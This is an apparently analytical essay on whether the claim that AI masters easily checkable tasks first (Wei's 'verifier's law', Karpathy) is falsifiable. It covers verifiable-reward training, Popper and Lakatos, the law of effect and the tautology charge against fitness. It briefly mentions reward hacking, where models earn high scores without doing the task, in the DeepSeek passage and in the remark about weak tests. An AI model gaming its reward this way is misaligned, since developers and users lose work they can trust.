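# Is the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first falsifiable, or nearly true by definition?

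## What the thesis says and what it is accused of

The verifiability thesis is the claim that artificial intelligence learns a task sooner, and with less trouble, the more easily and reliably someone can check the results. Its two best-known statements appeared in 2025. Jason Wei, a researcher who had worked on language models at Google and OpenAI, published one in July under the name "verifier's law", and Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, published a similar one in November. People use the thesis to explain why language models are strong at mathematics and programming but much less consistent at tasks such as business strategy, and to guess what AI will learn to do next.

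Whether the thesis explains anything depends on what "checkable" means. If a task counts as checkable if and only if AI learns it, no counterexample is possible and the thesis explains nothing. Its defenders have a particular training method in mind, so they don't think the thesis is empty.

### How a check becomes training

A verifier is any procedure, program, model or person that judges whether a proposed result is good. Nathan Lambert, who helped develop the training method, gives two examples in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the first, a model has to add up the primes below 20 and put the final number in a box. A short program extracts the number and returns 1 if it equals 77 and 0 if it doesn't. In the second, the model has to write a function that computes Fibonacci numbers. The program runs the function on a few inputs with known outputs (the tenth number should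 be 55) and returns 1 if every test passes. Some developers give partial credit in proportion to the number of tests passed. Programs like these can't judge an explanation of opportunity cost, because the judge has to weigh clarity and completeness. For such requests, developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to imitate human judgments.

In *Tulu 3*, Lambert and colleagues (2024) gave the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to training that replaces the reward model with an automatic check. They had first meant to call it learning from "ground truth", but a check doesn't always need a single true answer to compare with, since many different programs can pass the same tests. The blog post *Rethinking Verifiability* adds that some tasks come with their own check, such as a coding problem with tests, while a competition mathematics problem is easy to check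 only for someone who has the answer key. Without the key, checking an answer is nearly as hard as finding one. The developer has the key during training, but the model has to work without it afterwards.

The run that DeepSeek-AI (2025) described in *DeepSeek-R1* shows how the pieces fit together. DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company, and the model in question, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went through this training without first studying human-written examples of reasoning. At each step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 separate attempts at each, 512 in all. A program then scored the attempts, by comparing final answers in mathematics and by running test cases in programming. (The model also earned reward for laying out its answers in a set format, which we can ignore here.) Next, the training algorithm compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question:

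$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, and its "advantage" $A_i$ is how many standard deviations that score lies above or below the group's average. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the text of above-average attempts more likely and the text of the others less likely. It also limits how much a single update can change the model. It then moves on to the next 32 questions.

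DeepSeek repeated this 10,400 times, for a total of about 5.3 million scored attempts. Over the run, the model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong school students.

If all 16 attempts at a question are wrong, every score equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question, even though the checker made no mistakes. The same happens when all 16 are right. So a perfect pass-or-fail check doesn't help with a task the model never gets right, even by luck. Partial credit can help because it separates bad attempts from worse ones.

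The quality of the check matters too. DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn high scores without doing the job well. Lambert and colleagues tried adding a reward model's scores to the automatic check and got noisier results than with the check alone. Their gains from training against checks were also quite narrow. In the smaller of the two models with full results, the score on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, rose from 84.3 to 87.6, while the average over all their benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8. In the larger model, the GSM8K score stayed at 93.5, probably because there was little left to gain. These results are what we would expect if the thesis were true, but they support it only weakly, because the team trained only on tasks with good checks and so could not compare them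 with tasks that lacked good checks.

By the end of 2025, every major laboratory was training models this way. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) called it the "de facto new major stage" in building a language model.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's version

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku takes a while to solve but only a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Other tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it did a population any good. After these examples, Wei states the law: "The ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how ..." Wei then makes a bolder claim: "All tasks that are possible to solve and easy to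 verify will be solved ..."

Wei spells out "verifiable" as five properties:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict follows the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to one problem from better to worse.

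Wei uses "proportional" loosely. Nobody has a unit for verifiability or for ease of training, and Wei doesn't say how much each of the five properties should count. Read charitably, the claim is that a task becomes easier to train on as it gains more of the properties, or gains them to a higher degree. This claim compares tasks, whereas the sentence about all tasks predicts that AI will solve every task in a certain class. A single unsolved task would refute that prediction, but only if the prediction had a deadline. Wei gives a rough one later, when discussing AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking on a large scale. Wei believes that any solvable problem with all five properties "will be solved in the next few years".

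Wei's evidence is the history of benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Most of them are easy to verify, and AI has solved most of them so far. But Wei also says that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years has the first four properties, and that a benchmark without them would have trouble becoming popular. If nearly all the tests are easy to check, their history can show that AI solves checkable tasks, but not that it solves them sooner than other tasks. Karpathy later made the related point that benchmarks are verifiable "almost by construction".

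Wei closes by recommending a blog post by the programmer Alperen Keles, who had argued in March 2025 that "verifiability is the limit" of what programmers can hand over to language models. Keles's example was web design. A person can see at a glance whether a page looks right, but checking the server behind it requires preparing inputs and inspecting outputs. Keles guessed that this was why language models had caught on faster for web design. (Keles narrowed the claim that November, in *Verification is Not the Silver Bullet* (2025).) The verifier in that example is a person with a purpose in mind, which differs from a program that scores millions of attempts.

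*Verifiability* (Karpathy, 2025) argues from the history of computing. Someone in the 1980s who wanted to know which jobs computers would change should have asked whether a person could write down the rule for doing the work, as they could for typing and bookkeeping. With neural networks, the programmer states an objective instead of writing the rule, and training searches for a program that does well by it. Karpathy concludes that the question to ask about a job now is whether one can check the result. Older software "easily automates what you can specify", and the new kind "what you can verify".

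Karpathy's criterion is how far an AI can practise, which requires an environment with three properties. It must be resettable, so that the model can start again after a failed attempt, efficient, so that the model can make many attempts, and rewardable, meaning that an automated process can score each attempt.

These conditions overlap with Wei's five properties, but the two lists don't pick out the same tasks. Wei doesn't mention being able to start a task again, though this matters for training an AI on something like negotiating a merger. And Karpathy doesn't require that people agree on what a good result is. Karpathy lists "amount of time spent watching videos" with mathematics and code among the tasks that should progress fast. A computer can measure that time, and an AI can learn to increase it. But viewers will disagree about whether the videos are good, so "recommend good videos"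 fails Wei's test of objective truth while "keep people watching" passes it. Two people could therefore both accept the verifiability thesis and still disagree about whether a given task is verifiable.

Karpathy's version is also the more cautious. He says that verifiable tasks progress rapidly while many others "lag by comparison", including creative and strategic work and tasks that need common sense about the real world. He does not promise that AI will solve every verifiable task. He revised the account in 2026.

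### A cause and a forecast

Both writers treat two claims as one, though one could be true without the other. The first is a causal claim about what happens during training. When answers can be checked easily and accurately, a model can make more attempts and learn more from each of them. In Wei's words, "you can take a lot of gradient steps", where a gradient step is one adjustment of the model's weights. A researcher can test this claim by keeping the task the same and making the checker better or worse.

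The other claim is a forecast that AI will master checkable tasks first. It is right only if good checks help enough to outweigh whatever else makes one task harder than another. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, put verification first among the reasons why AI progress is so uneven, in a talk published as *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* (2025). Toner said a good reward signal is why mathematics and code are "barreling along", while planning a child's summer camps, which is not intellectually demanding, offers no obvious signal to train on. But Toner also listed other reasons, such as whether the relevant facts fit into text that a model can read and whether the work requires a body. If those matter enough, the forecast could fail even if the causal claim is true.

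The forecast could also come true for reasons other than checkability. Mathematics and programming have good checkers, but they also have huge amounts of written material to learn from, and AI companies care about them a great deal. If AI gets good at them first, that would fit the thesis, but the training material or the companies' priorities could also explain it.

People do make real predictions with the forecasting half. Redwood Research's 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of that year AI would succeed about half the time on certain programming projects that would take a person years or even decades. The prediction covers only projects that are easy and cheap to verify and need few new ideas. Unlike Wei's law, it has a date and a success rate. But because of the restriction on new ideas, a failure on a project that needed them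 wouldn't count against the prediction, and a success wouldn't show that ease of checking alone had made the difference.

### The complaint

The charge that the thesis is empty can be set out as an argument.

1. A critic points to a task that is possible to solve and looks cheap to check. Developers have trained AI on it, and AI still can't do it.
2. A proponent replies that the check was inadequate. Perhaps it was too slow or too noisy, or it gave no partial credit.
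3. The proponent has no way to tell an adequate check from an inadequate one except by seeing whether AI learned the task.
4. So every failure shows that the check was inadequate, every success shows that it was adequate, and nothing that anyone could observe would count against the thesis.

The argument depends on step 3. The reply in step 2 is reasonable by itself, because some checks are bad. A set of tests that covers a tenth of what a program should do will pass many broken programs, and a model trained on those tests will learn to write such programs.

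Wei has an answer to step 3, at least in theory, because anyone can measure most of the five properties before training starts. They can time the check, count how many solutions it handles at once, ask several experts whether they agree about what counts as good, and compare the checker's results with the experts' judgments. The charge would not apply to a proponent who did this in advance and then stood by the result.

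The list is vague enough that a proponent can avoid being held to it. Its only threshold is "a few seconds". Low noise means that the verdict is as closely tied to quality "as possible", and when AI fails at a task, no one can show that the checker met that standard. The fifth property, continuous reward, is looser still. Wei admits that most benchmarks lack it, since an answer is simply right or wrong, but says that one can get a continuous reward by averaging over many examples. An average shows the developer how the model is doing overall, but it gives the model no information about how close it came on a problem it got wrong. A proponent can therefore say that a pass-or-fail task has continuous reward when AI succeeds at it and lacks it when AI fails.

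The word "verifiable" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify who does the verifying. A commentary on Karpathy's post, published by the technology publisher O'Reilly, describes how the software developer Tim Bray read an AI-written biography of himself and found many small errors that nobody else would have caught. The facts of Bray's life are verifiable in the sense that Bray can verify them, but the system might have to ask him before publishing. The commentary is sympathetic to Karpathy and contains no accusation of circular reasoning. But the example shows how easily one could call the task checkable or uncheckable to suit the outcome.

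Wei's law is also hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve". If AI never cracks some easily checked problem, a proponent can say that it may have no solution within anyone's reach. A proponent can also account for cases where AI does well at something that is hard to check. Karpathy allows that an unverifiable skill may still arrive by imitation or by the "magic of generalization", when practice on one kind of task improves another. That may well happen, and Lambert reports that gains from this sort of training carry over to some subjects the model never practised. But unless someone says beforehand how much carry-over to expect, success at an uncheckable task won't count against the thesis any more than failure at a checkable one does.

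The best support for step 3 is a small experiment in a 2026 post, *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*. Its author asked 12 models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper, in which two programs debate what digit an image shows before a judge that sees only six pixels. Each model had three tries, and the author scored every try against a list of 14 requirements. Almost no attempt reproduced the experiment correctly until GPT-5. The author argues that in 2023 the task would have looked unsuitable for training with verifiable rewards, because the attempts were so uniformly poor that their scores would have differed little. A few years later, the same 14 requirements separated good attempts from bad ones on the same task.

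If that is right, calling a task "unverifiable" sometimes means that current models are bad at it, which is the circularity the critic suspects. I would not rely heavily on the example, though, because it is one task and nobody trained a model on it. By the author's count, the number of requirements met was already rising from GPT-3.5 onward, so partial credit showed differences between early models that a pass-or-fail verdict missed. Training instead needs differences among one model's attempts at the same question, as in DeepSeek's formula. A developer can look for those before training by collecting some attempts and seeing whether their scores vary. That would let the proponent test for adequacy without waiting for success. But checkability would then depend partly on the model, since the same task with the same checker could pass the test with one model and fail it with a weaker one.

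## Tautology, unfalsifiability and rescue after the fact

People who call the verifiability thesis empty may mean any of three things. They may mean that it is a tautology, true because of what its words mean. They may mean that it is unfalsifiable, so that no observation anyone could describe in advance and then make would show it to be false. Or they may mean that its defenders rescue it by changing it or reinterpreting the evidence each time a prediction fails. Each charge needs different evidence, and one can be true even if another is false.

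### Three charges and how to prove them

Whether a statement is a tautology depends on what its terms mean, not on experimental results. "AI learns the tasks it is able to learn" is a tautology because denying it is a contradiction. The verifiability thesis would also be a tautology if "checkable" meant "learnable by AI", but not if it means that results can be checked quickly and accurately.

Every tautology is unfalsifiable, but many unfalsifiable statements aren't tautologies. "AI will one day write a novel as good as *Middlemarch*" might be false, since the meanings of its words don't settle whether it is true. But however long we wait without seeing such a novel, a believer can say that it is still to come. A critic can show that a claim is unfalsifiable by describing the outcomes that would look worst for it and showing that it is compatible with all of them. Wei's sentence about all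 tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify is unfalsifiable whenever someone repeats it without a deadline.

The charge of rescue is about what people did, so a critic needs a record of a prediction, its failure, and a change that someone made afterwards. Suppose a man says that the number 12 bus is never late. On Monday it comes ten minutes late, and he says he wasn't counting Mondays. His original claim was neither a tautology nor unfalsifiable, since Monday's bus refuted it. The fault lies in his reply. (A tautology never needs this kind of help.)

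One complaint is that when AI fails at a checkable task, proponents can always blame the check. Doing so is an attempt to rescue the thesis after the fact. If AI's success is the only sign of a good check, the thesis also becomes a tautology and therefore unfalsifiable.

### Popper's criterion

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed falsifiability as the mark of a scientific theory. *Science: Conjectures and Refutations* (Popper, 1957), a lecture, describes how he came to the idea. In it he recalls telling the psychologist Alfred Adler in 1919 about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case without having seen the child, and said he could be sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as part of that experience too.

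Popper objected that Adler's theory could explain any behaviour. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who dies trying to save a child. According to the theory, both men suffer from feelings of inferiority. The first needs to prove to himself that he dares to commit a crime, and the second that he dares to attempt a rescue.

Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that the sun bends passing starlight, so stars that appear close to the sun should look slightly out of place. Astronomers can test this by photographing those stars during an eclipse and comparing the picture with one taken at night. Arthur Eddington's expedition did this in 1919 and found the shift. If the stars had appeared in their usual places, that would have been strong evidence against the theory.

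Popper concluded that a theory is scientific only if some conceivable observation would refute it, and he thought some theories were more open to refutation than others. He also held that a successful prediction supports a theory only if people who didn't know the theory would have expected something else. By this standard, AI's success at competition mathematics is weak support for the claim that AI masters checkable tasks first, because the amount of training material was reason enough to expect it. A riskier prediction would concern a checkable task that had little training material and that no company had much reason to care about.

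Popper wanted people to agree beforehand on which observations would refute a theory, and he doubted that psychoanalysts had ever done so. He thought Adler's theory was unfalsifiable from the start, but that Marxism became unfalsifiable over time. Early Marxists made testable predictions about the coming revolution, and when these failed, their followers rescued the theory by reinterpreting both it and the evidence to make them agree.

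Popper did not think unfalsifiable ideas were worthless. He accepted that Adler and Freud might well have seen important things, and that many scientific theories began as myths nobody could test. If the verifiability thesis turned out to be unfalsifiable as it stands, it could still be a useful hint about where to look for progress in AI, but its supporters couldn't cite AI's record as evidence for it.

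### When to blame an assumption

Popper's criterion is harder to apply than the eclipse example suggests, because nobody can test a theory by itself. A prediction also depends on auxiliary assumptions, such as claims about the instruments and the circumstances. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine.

Lakatos (1968), in *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, gives an imaginary example. Astronomers want to test a theory of gravity on a distant system of objects that only a radio telescope can detect. The telescope's readings contradict the theory. But the astronomers worked out the objects' positions with a theory of how radio telescopes work, which has nothing to do with gravity, and they could blame that theory instead. In symbols, the prediction $O$ follows from the theory $T$ together with auxiliary assumptions $A_1$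 to $A_n$:

$$(T \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O$$

If $O$ fails to happen, at least one item in the brackets is false, but logic alone can't identify which.

For the verifiability thesis, $O$ might be that AI will have learned a certain task by a certain date. To derive that, a proponent has to assume that the check is accurate, that the task is possible, that developers put enough computing power into it, and that the model gets it right often enough for training to have something to reward. Any of these assumptions could be false. So if AI hasn't learned the task by that date, a proponent who says the check was inaccurate isn't necessarily making an excuse.

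Chemists once had good reason to blame an assumption rather than a theory. According to Prout's theory, all atoms are compounds of hydrogen atoms, so every element's atomic weight should be a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. The chemist Jean Stas measured chlorine at 35.5. Lakatos points out that this contradicts Prout only if the gas was a pure element, and that chemists believed it was pure because they trusted their purification methods. Ordinary chlorine is in fact a mixture of atoms with weights of about 35 and 37, which chemical purification doesn't separate, so a defender of Prout who blamed the sample would have been right.

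Lakatos's test for telling that kind of defence from the one about the bus is whether the changed theory makes predictions that the old one didn't, and whether some of them come true. The mixture explanation passed both parts of the test. It implied that sorting chlorine atoms by weight would separate them into two groups, and physicists later found that it does. Lakatos calls a series of changes like this "progressive" and a series without new predictions "degenerating". An ad hoc rescue is a change that saves a theory from a failed prediction without yielding a new testable one.

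Suppose developers train a model against a set of programming tests, and it still writes faulty programs. A proponent of the verifiability thesis says the tests were too weak. If the proponent says nothing more, this is an ad hoc rescue. But the proponent might add that the tests don't include empty inputs, and predict that a model trained with tests for empty inputs will improve more than one given the same amount of extra training on the old tests. This defence is scientific because it could turn out to be wrong.

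Lakatos presented his test as an improvement on Popper's views, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) calls it a radical revision of them. He was certainly more lenient than Popper, who would not let a physicist say that all bodies obey Newton's laws except for seventeen anomalous ones. Lakatos allowed unexplained exceptions, provided scientists kept treating them as problems to solve. He also thought that nobody should abandon a refuted theory before a better one is available, because every theory has known counterexamples from the beginning. On this view, one checkable task that AI fails to learn would not be reason enough to abandon the verifiability thesis. A rival theory that explained the failure, and explained AI's successes at least as well, would be a much stronger reason.

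Lakatos's test has no time limit, so a defender can always say that the new predictions will come true eventually. Proponents of the verifiability thesis should therefore attach a date to any new prediction.

### The law of effect

Psychologists had a very similar argument in the 1940s about the law from which reinforcement learning ultimately gets its name. Edward Thorndike's law of effect is, roughly, that animals come to repeat behaviour that has satisfying results. Later psychologists called such a result a reinforcer, and some defined a reinforcer as any stimulus that strengthens the behaviour just before it. With that definition, "reinforcers strengthen behaviour" sounds like a tautology.

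In *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, Postman (1947) argued that one can usually find out what satisfies an animal only by watching what it learns, so one can't then use the satisfaction to explain the learning. A critic could reword the law as "The animal does what it does because it does it", though Postman admitted that this was probably not quite fair.

Thorndike's law of effect wasn't circular, because he had defined satisfaction separately. He called a state of affairs satisfying if the animal does nothing to avoid it and often acts to reach it or keep it. An experimenter could test for this before any learning took place, but by Postman's account, Thorndike and his colleagues made no significant attempt to do so. Proponents of the verifiability thesis risk the same criticism if they consult Wei's five properties only after they know how the training went.

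Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, gave a bolder defence, arguing that psychologists could define reinforcers by their effect on learning and still have a law that might be false. His argument starts with an intelligent Martian who knows nothing about rewards and is watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after many runs it nearly always turns right. The Martian notes what happens only on right turns. The rat twists its body to the right, gets nearer to a green wall, the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus, and ends up in a box with knots in the wood, where it finds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian changes these things one at a time and finds that only the seeds matter much, and that they matter most when the rat hasn't eaten for a while.

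So far the Martian has learned only that sunflower seeds strengthen a hungry rat's right turns in this maze, a claim that could have been false. The Martian now defines a reinforcer as anything that strengthens at least one response. This definition doesn't settle whether the seeds will also strengthen pressing a lever, pulling a chain or rolling a marble. They do, and so do other foods, and water for a thirsty rat. The Martian concludes that whatever strengthens one learnable response will strengthen all the others, which Meehl calls the Weak Law of Effect.

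He also says that the law would be false if a stimulus strengthened one response but not another, when the animal is known to be capable of learning both. The definition of a reinforcer doesn't exclude such a finding, so the law isn't a tautology.

Meehl compares this with Newton's definition of force as what accelerates a mass. A physicist can't tell from the definition where forces will turn up. Hans Christian Ørsted had to discover that a wire carrying a current exerts a force on a compass needle.

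The Strong Law of Effect is the further claim that all learning requires a reinforcer of this general kind. To refute it, an experimenter would have to show that an animal learned something with no such reinforcer present, or could have learned the same thing without one. Meehl called the claim a "rash inductive leap" but left open whether it was true.

### Objections to Meehl's answer

The word "learnable" is the most obvious possible source of circularity in the Weak Law. A rat can't learn to respond to a difference that it can't perceive, and some sequences of actions are too complicated for it. Sometimes another response gets in the way. In Meehl's example, a very hungry cat has to carry a piece of fresh liver across a room, put it in a box, and come back for a food reward, but it will presumably eat the liver instead. If psychologists called a response unlearnable whenever food failed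 to strengthen it, the Weak Law could never be falsified. Meehl avoids this by calling a response learnable if experience of any sort has been shown to strengthen it, with no mention of reinforcers. Wei's phrase "possible to solve" needs a similar independent definition.

Even with that definition, the law has exceptions that are harder to explain away than the cat. An animal may keep making a response that has relieved its anxiety, even though the experimenter consistently rewards a different one with food. Meehl says that some opposing force must be at work and that experiments will have to show what it is. That is an acceptable research plan, but the opposing force doesn't explain the animal's behavior until somebody identifies it separately.

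Meehl also notes that when food fails to strengthen a response, psychologists hardly ever ask what is wrong with the food. They look for a fault in the apparatus, or suspect that they have asked too much of the animal. He takes this as a sign of how well established the law is, but a critic could equally conclude that nobody allows a failure to count against it. Lakatos's test would help decide between these readings, because it depends on whether the psychologists go on to find a fault, correct it, and see the animal learn.

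The Strong Law is harder to refute. In some experiments, rats first explore a maze without food. Once they begin to find food at the end, their errors drop sharply. They seem to have learned the maze before they had any reward, which ought to refute the law. But the errors dropped after a reward, and the law doesn't specify how much reward is needed or how soon it must work. Someone determined to save the law could add that the empty maze was slightly rewarding, and that weak early rewards speed up learning from strong ones later. Meehl admits that without amounts and times, it would be difficult to design an experiment that refutes the Strong Law. So a law can be nearly unfalsifiable because it is vague, even if it isn't circular. The verifiability thesis has the same problem when a proponent doesn't specify how good a check has to be or how soon AI should learn the task.

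The statement that sunflower seeds strengthen right turns in this maze could have been false, so it has content and is not circular, even without Meehl's second situation. Meehl says much the same about such statements. But each one covers only the response that the experimenter had already tried, so a collection of them would be of little use for forecasting what an animal or an AI will learn next. That requires something that carries over to new cases, which is why the second situation is still needed.

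There is also a practical complaint that we still have to try something out before we know whether it is a reinforcer. Meehl replies that no definition could tell us what the world is like before we investigate it. With enough experience, psychologists can also predict from physical properties what will be reinforcing. Once they know that non-toxic substances containing sugar reinforce behaviour in species from rats to humans, they can predict the effect of a sugary food that no animal has ever tasted. Although they found this property by studying learning, they can now measure it without further learning studies.

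### Survival of the fittest

Evolutionary biology has faced the same charge. If "the fittest" means the organisms that survive and leave the most offspring, then "survival of the fittest" means that the survivors survive.

According to *Is Darwinism a Metaphysical Research Program?* (Dolbeault, 2024), Popper never doubted that species had evolved and objected only to the scientific standing of natural selection as the explanation. He called natural selection "almost tautological" in 1972 and 1974. To test whether well-adapted species survive, biologists would have to measure adaptation separately from survival, and he thought this so difficult that they were tempted to define one by the other. Popper also imagined biologists finding exactly three species of bacteria on Mars. They would say that only these three had been well enough adapted to survive, and they would give the same explanation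 if they found one species or none.

According to *Popper and Darwinism* (2010), Popper took some of this back in a 1977 lecture, published the next year. In a passage reprinted online as *Karl Popper on the scientific status of Darwin's theory of evolution* (2010), he observes that several leading biologists had called natural selection a tautology while also crediting it with great explanatory power. The two claims are incompatible, since a tautology explains nothing. Popper counts himself among "the culprits" and says he has changed his mind about whether the theory is testable.

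Dolbeault argues that this was a much narrower retraction than people often take it to be. On his reading, Popper now called only a restricted version of the theory testable. That version left out sexual selection, in which a trait such as a peacock's tail spreads because it attracts mates, and Popper thought that sexual selection had already refuted it. He still considered the broader version, which biologists actually use, hard to test. This is less serious than it sounds, because even if the general theory is hard to test, many claims about particular traits are not. Popper himself mentions industrial melanism, the spread of dark moths in areas blackened by soot. A biologist can measure how well each moth's wings match the bark before birds have eaten any, and then record which moths survive.

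In 1979 Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed a more general answer, the propensity interpretation of fitness. A propensity is a tendency that a thing has because of its physical make-up, whether or not it shows. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. On this account an organism's fitness is the number of offspring it can be expected to have, given its traits and its environment:

$$E = \sum_{n} n \, p_n$$

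Here $p_n$ is the probability that the organism leaves exactly $n$ offspring. Suppose one plant has an even chance of leaving four offspring or none, so its fitness is 2, and a second plant is certain to leave one, so its fitness is 1. If the first plant leaves none, the less fit plant leaves more offspring. This was impossible under the old definition, because the fitter plant was whichever one left more offspring.

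The account has had critics, including Beatty. Sober (2001) reports in *Two Faces of Fitness* that ten years later Beatty and a co-author asked why fitness should depend on a single generation, when one could count grandchildren or later descendants instead. Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends a version that lets biologists specify the number of generations, and argues that it solves the problem of circular explanation.

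The propensity account leaves a problem that matters more for the verifiability thesis. The general statement that organisms with more expected offspring will usually leave more offspring is still close to a truth about probability. The biological content is in specific claims, such as "dark wings raise a moth's expected number of offspring in sooty woods". Similarly, if a proponent defined verifiability as a tendency to be easy for AI to learn, the thesis would avoid the crude version of the tautology charge but still have almost no content. The proponent has to name the features of a check that produce the tendency.

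Naming the good checks still wouldn't show that they cause AI's success. In *Trait fitness is not a propensity, but fitness variation is*, Sober points out that two traits that always occur together must have the same fitness, even when one helps the organism survive and the other is useless or harmful. Similarly, if the tasks with good checks also have plentiful training material, AI's success on them doesn't show which of the two is responsible.

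### Measuring the predictor separately

In both older disputes, a law that sounded circular gained empirical content once people measured the predictor independently of the outcome it was meant to predict. Researchers can record the moth's colouring before birds have a chance to eat it. Meehl's Martian identifies a reinforcer from the outcome of one experiment and uses it to predict the outcome of another.

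A proponent of the verifiability thesis could avoid circularity in two ways. The more direct way is to measure properties such as Wei's before training begins. The other is to find a type of check that works in one training run, then predict how well it will work for different tasks. If training with a check that compares final answers has improved a model's algebra, a proponent might predict that a similar check will improve its chemistry calculations. Calling the check good for chemistry only after seeing the chemistry scores would be circular.

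Measuring checkability in advance answers only the charge of tautology. The thesis could still be unfalsifiable if, like the Strong Law, it didn't specify amounts and times. Its defenders could also rescue it after each failure by naming a sixth property that the check had lacked. And the measurements have to be possible, which depends on exactly what makes a result easy and reliable to check.

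## What counts as cheaply verifiable

Jason Wei uses writing the code for a website like Instagram as an example of a task that is easy to verify. Writing it takes a team of engineers many years, but according to *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, any layperson can quickly check that the site is "working properly". This is true if working properly means that photos upload and comments appear, but a layperson can't tell whether the site is secure. Uploading a few photos shows that uploading works, whereas the site is secure only if no sequence of inputs, including ones nobody has thought of yet, lets a stranger read private messages. The same website can therefore be easy or nearly impossible to verify, depending on who is checking and what they are checking for.

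### Who checks, and against what standard

People would call several things "checking" an AI's web search result, and these take very different amounts of work. Web search looks easy to verify because anyone can click on a link to find out whether the AI made it up, as *LLM's Verification Problem* (2026) points out. To find out whether the page supports what the AI said, someone has to read it, and to find out whether the page is right, they may have to be an expert.

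Philosophical reasoning looks much harder to check. Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, says it should be among the least verifiable tasks, but describes a benchmark for it. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, put together over a thousand arguments about decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Experts and AI models both score each argument, and the researchers compare the scores. Models have improved steadily on this benchmark for three years, and Todd expects them to match human experts in the first half of 2028 if the trend continues.

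This task is as easy to check as an exam with an answer key if the standard is agreement with the experts, and the models' progress then fits the verifiability thesis. But the experts may be wrong, so if the standard is whether the arguments are good, there is no answer key and the same progress looks like a counterexample. A proponent and a critic could each claim the result without misusing the word "verifiable". *LLM's Verification Problem* excludes subjective tasks from its discussion, but that doesn't help much here, because people would still have to agree on which tasks are subjective.

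### Cheap compared with what

Wei's essay begins with tasks that are easier to check than to do, which is a comparison between two amounts of work. It later defines verifiability by five properties, one of which is that a solution can be checked within a few seconds, an absolute amount of time. A task can meet one of these standards and fail the other. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers, Wei's example, takes about as much work as computing it, so the task is a poor candidate by the first standard. But a computer does the sum in a tiny fraction of a second, and a program could score millions of attempts in an afternoon. An engineering design that takes ten years to produce and a month to check might easily meet the first standard, but nobody could train a model on millions of month-long checks.

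For training, the time and money each check takes matter more than how they compare with doing the task, because they limit how many attempts a developer can score. The comparison matters to someone deciding whether to hand a job to an AI, since delegating saves no time if checking the work takes as long as doing it.

How long checking takes depends on the method, such as whether the checker reads a program or runs it. Wei lists some data-processing programs as tasks where checking is no quicker than doing, because following someone else's code takes as long as writing it. But Wei also says that good test cases make it quick to check any solution to a coding problem.

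Sometimes a task becomes easier to check because someone finds a new method, even though the task hasn't changed. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices (square tables of numbers) by the school method takes a billion multiplications, and the obvious way to check the answer is to repeat them all. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a faster way to check whether $AB = C$. His method picks a random column $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which takes about three million multiplications. If $C$ is wrong, the comparison exposes the error at least half the time, so 20 comparisons with fresh random columns will miss it less than once in a million.

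The phrase "cheaply and reliably" in the thesis also suggests that the two go together, which doesn't seem to be true in robotics. In *No Free Checker*, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 150 ways of judging what a robot has done and compared them by availability (how cheap, early and frequent the verdicts are) and credibility (how much you can infer about the task from a high score).

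A person watching the robot can judge most directly whether it succeeded, but people are slow and expensive. A written rule such as "the cup is on the shelf" is easy to apply in a simulation, where the program has the position of every object. In a real kitchen, the program has to estimate positions from cameras and may get them wrong. A trained model can score every moment of a recording, but the accuracy of its scores depends on how well it generalizes to scenes unlike those it was trained on. The robot's own uncertainty is the easiest signal to get, but it is only indirectly related to whether the cup is on the shelf. Wan and colleagues conclude that the more available a signal is, the less credible it is.

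It is hard to say which of two tasks is more verifiable when one has a free check that is often wrong and the other has an expensive check that is nearly always right. To rank them, someone has to decide how much money the extra accuracy is worth.

### A category defined by what is missing

People who use the thesis often divide tasks into easy to verify and hard to verify. Some writers on AI safety object that "hard to verify" is not a natural kind (a group whose members share more than a label). These tasks all lack an easy, reliable check, but for unrelated reasons.

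Wei's bison-and-broccoli diet is hard to check because the effects take years to appear. A business strategy may be hard to check today but fairly easy in six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. Robot trials take time on real machines. *LLM's Verification Problem* would presumably call all of these expensive to verify. But *Benchmarking Real Work* distinguishes tasks where it's hard to tell whether someone has reached the goal from tasks where the goal itself is unclear. Waiting six months won't reveal whether a research agenda is promising if experts still disagree about what makes an agenda promising.

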